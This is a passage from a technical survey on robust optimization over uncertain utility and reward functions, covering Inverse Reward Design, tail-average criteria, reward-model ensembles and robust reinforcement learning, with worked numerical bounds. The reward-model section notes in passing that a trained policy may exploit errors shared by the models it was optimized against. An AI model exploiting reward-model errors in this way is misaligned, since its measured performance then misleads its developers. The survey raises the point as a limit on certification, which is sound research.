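where σ is the standard deviation of the utility difference between the two treatments. The bound follows from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality: if one treatment were much better on average, the difference could not favour the other treatment for a large share of the weights. For α = 0.8 the loss is at most half of σ, and for α = 0.2 it is at most twice σ. With several stages of treatment, the losses add up.

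Their robust policy maximizes the worst utility over an ellipsoid of weights with radius δ around the average. If we ignore the requirement that weights be nonnegative, this is the same as maximizing m − δs, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a treatment's utility, so δ has the same role as z in Delage and Mannor's problem. For a normal distribution, δ = 1.645 means that the utility falls below the worst case with probability 5%. Without normality, the best upper bound on this probability is 1/(1 + δ²), or 27%.

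Zitovsky and colleagues also bound the average utility lost through this caution, but one version of their bound is too low. Suppose one treatment has utility 1 for all weights, while another averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With δ = 1, the treatments score 1 and 0.9 under the robust criterion, so the robust policy chooses the first and loses 0.2 on average. This version of the bound multiplies δ by the standard deviation of the chosen treatment, which gives zero here. Using the standard deviation of the treatment with the best average gives a valid bound of 0.3. Their looser bound, which uses the largest possible standard deviation, is also valid.

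All these probabilities depend on the model of the questionnaire answers. Zitovsky and colleagues point out that the ellipsoid may miss the patient's true weights if the model is poorly calibrated.

### Inverse Reward Design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, sampled reward functions to protect a robot against mistakes in the reward function its designer wrote. A designer usually writes the function with particular environments in mind, and it may give absurd results in others. Their method therefore treats the written function as evidence about the intended reward.

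The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let w be the true weights and φ the average features of the paths that the written reward produces in the training environment. The method assumes that the probability of the designer writing this reward is proportional to

exp(κ w·φ),

where κ expresses how good the designer is at the task. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible w after seeing the written reward. The exact calculation would require planning for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways. One used a sample of alternative rewards, and the other treated the robot's training behaviour as if it were a set of human demonstrations.

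If the training environment contains no lava, the weight on lava does not affect behaviour there. The written reward then provides no information about this weight, so it remains as uncertain in the posterior as in the prior. Maximizing the average reward would ignore this uncertainty, because it gives the same result as planning with the average weights. The robot instead draws a set of weights from the posterior and chooses the path whose lowest reward over the set is highest.

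The experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot's features identified the terrain directly. In the harder ones, the robot received 50 noisy measurements whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers recorded the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

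The robots that planned for the worst sampled weights entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The article shows the rates in bar charts, without exact values. All the methods did worse when the designer defined the reward through a terrain classifier. For robots that took the reward literally, this was because the classifier could mistake a lava cell for the target. Those that planned for the worst case had to infer the weights from behaviour planned in terrain that was already classified, and this was harder because classification transforms the measurements non-linearly.

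Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not give a violation guarantee, but the finite-list bound could supply one. If each of 20 steps has four possible moves with fixed effects, there are 4²⁰ paths, or about 1.1 trillion. For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, 831 independent weight vectors are enough. Under the true posterior, the probability that the chosen path's reward is below its lowest sampled reward would then be at most 5%. We could conclude little about the real designer from this if the posterior were wrong, for example because no weighted sum of the features could express what the designer wanted.

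### The minimum per path and per time step

The robot can take the worst case over the sampled weights in two ways. It can find the lowest total reward for the path, or find the lowest reward at each time step and add these up.

Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar cells, X and Y. One sampled reward function gives −5 for X and 1 for Y, and the other gives 1 for X and −5 for Y. Both give the path a total of −4, so the minimum per path is −4. The minimum per time step is −5 for each cell, or −10 in total. If a detour has a total reward of −6, a robot using the minimum per path crosses the cells, while a robot using the minimum per time step takes the detour.

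In an initial comparison, taking the minimum per time step was substantially more robust. The researchers attribute this to small samples, which may not contain any weight vector that is pessimistic about every terrain at once. If there are ten unfamiliar terrains and each sampled vector penalizes each of them independently with probability 1/2, a vector penalizes all ten with probability 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of 20 vectors does so is about 2%. The minimum per time step only requires that each terrain be penalized by at least one vector, and for any particular terrain the chance of that is 99.9999%.

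The certificate for finite lists also covers the path this more cautious rule selects. The rule's guaranteed level is never higher than the path's lowest sampled total, so the path's total under a new reward function is no more likely to fall below the guaranteed level than below that lowest total.

Like other worst-case rules over utility functions, both rules depend on putting the functions on a common scale. If one path serves as the zero point, for instance, the robot selects it unless some other path is better for every sampled w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices of zero point and found that the average features from training worked best. They suspect that the best choice depends on the situation, and that this one worked best because the training and test maps were similar.

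Another drawback is that the cautious robot avoids all unfamiliar things, including valuable ones. They therefore expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

### Averaging the worst rewards

Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning, a method for learning from demonstrations, replaces the minimum with a tail average. The user chooses the decision with the highest average reward over a set share of the sampled reward functions, namely those under which that decision does worst. A share of 100% gives the ordinary average, and a very small share gives the minimum.

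The garden example shows how maximizing the tail average differs from discarding functions. The utility of spending x is 2w√x − x, with w uniform on [0.2, 1]. The lowest 30% of the weights average 0.32, so the tail average is 0.64√x − x. It is highest at x = 0.32², or about 0.10, which is between the robust solution of 0.04 and the 0.196 obtained by discarding 60 of 200 functions. At w = 0.2 the utility is 0.026, compared with −0.019 after discarding, because functions in the tail still influence the decision.

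The share is a setting that limits a violation probability but isn't one itself. The average of the worst 30% can't exceed the best utility among them, so at most 30% of functions can rate the decision below the tail average. In the garden example, 15% do. For a finite sample, the relaxed scenario program maximizes a tail average, and Garatti and Campi's certificate bounds how often a new function rates the decision below that program's level t.

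### Several learned reward models

Developers can also train several reward models on human judgements and optimize against the lowest of their scores, but the number of models limits what they can certify. Suppose a developer draws five models independently, does not use them to choose the policy, and takes the lowest of their five scores as the guaranteed level. The test bound then gives ε = 45% for β = 0.05 and 94% for β = 10⁻⁶. Certifying ε = 5% at β = 10⁻⁶ takes 270 models. If the developer used the same models to train the policy, these figures would be too optimistic, because the policy may have exploited errors in those models that new ones would not share.

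The meaning of the certificate also depends on what makes the models differ. If the developer trains all of them on the same judgements and varies only the random starting point, V is the probability that another starting point would produce a model with a score below the level. A mistake common to all the judgements affects every model, so the certificate can be correct even if the people who gave the judgements would dislike the result.

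### Staying close to a central utility function

Zhang and colleagues reduce caution by keeping the worst case near the analytic center of the utility set, which is the point that maximizes the product of the distances to the faces of the polyhedron. In one of their simulations, this central estimate became accurate long before the set became small:

| Questions answered | Largest error of the central estimate | Widest range of utilities still possible |
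|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 0.117 | 0.592 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.293 |

Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so after 50 questions the worst-case error over the full set is still several times the actual error.

The first scheme limits how many increments can move from their central values in the worst case. With Γ = 3, three increments can move within the ranges that the answers allow, while the others stay fixed. The second scheme shrinks the ranges gradually, using a parameter γ between 0 and 1. With nine increments and γ = 0.5, the increment that matters most keeps its full range, the second keeps 71% and the ninth keeps 33%. Setting γ = 1 restores the full worst case.

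Neither Γ nor γ is a probability. Zhang and colleagues note that either scheme can exclude the true utility function, but consider this less likely with the gradual scheme. A user who has a distribution over the utility set can measure the risk afterwards by drawing fresh functions. If 27 of 1,000 fresh functions rate the decision below its level, V is at most about 6.0% with β = 10⁻⁶.

The tests of the second scheme used portfolios of ten financial indices and simulated investors who answered 50 questions. They covered the 36 months from January 2017 to December 2019, and each portfolio was based on the previous 24 months of returns. For two S-shaped utility functions, the growth in wealth stayed close to that of an investor whose true utility function was known, whatever the value of γ. For a concave function, this was true for γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, but the results for γ = 1 were noticeably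 different. Limiting the portfolio's variance to twice the lowest possible variance reduced the difference.

The results suggest that full robustness can be unnecessary, but they are weak evidence for any particular γ, since they cover three utility functions and one three-year period. Also, four of the ten indices (a measure of expected stock-market volatility and three Treasury yields) are not assets an investor can buy directly.

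### Uncertain distributions of preferences

Hu and colleagues use a sample of a person's varying preferences to estimate how often each utility function applies. Since the sample may be small, they construct a set of plausible distributions and maximize the lowest average utility over it. One version of the set is an ellipsoid around the average increments. The other comes from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the sample average could vary.

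The adjusting parameter is a confidence level, the approximate probability that the set contains the true average. It therefore resembles 1 − β more than 1 − ε. Suppose that on 28 of 40 past occasions Hannah, who wavered between two jackets, used the utility function that favours jacket A. The usual normal approximation gives a 95% lower limit of 58% for the true share. Jacket A has utility 0.9 under this function and 0.4 under the other, so its average utility is at least 0.69 with about 95% confidence. But A can be the worse choice on up to 42% of occasions.

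Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe uncertainty by nested sets, each with its own confidence level. For example, a policy's reward might be between 0.9 and 1.1 with probability at least 50%, between 0.5 and 1.5 with probability at least 95%, and certainly between 0 and 2. The lowest possible average reward is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0, or 0.675, whereas the fully robust value is 0. The user doesn't need a complete distribution but has to justify the confidence levels.

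### Robust general utility in reinforcement learning

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, consider objectives that can be any smooth function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. One example is how evenly an exploring agent spreads its visits. Their method maximizes the worst utility over all parameter values within distance d₀ of an estimate.

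They treat d₀ as a known tolerance and attach no probability to it. For ordinary rewards, a user could base d₀ on the distribution of errors in the reward estimates. If these errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the worst case over the ball again has the form m − zs, and d₀ = 1.645σ limits the violation probability to 5%. Requiring the ball to contain the true rewards with probability 95% would be far more cautious, since with 500 separate rewards d₀ would have to be about 23.5σ.

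The theorems concern whether the algorithms converge. When the utility is sufficiently well behaved in the uncertain parameters, repeated small updates to the policy and the worst-case parameters approach a stationary point, where no small change to the policy improves its worst case. A second algorithm handles less well-behaved utilities. A stationary point may not be the best policy overall, and the theorems do not bound how often the policy would fall below the attained level under a new utility function. The experiments, on safety training for a language model and on exploration, also tested whether the algorithms converge.
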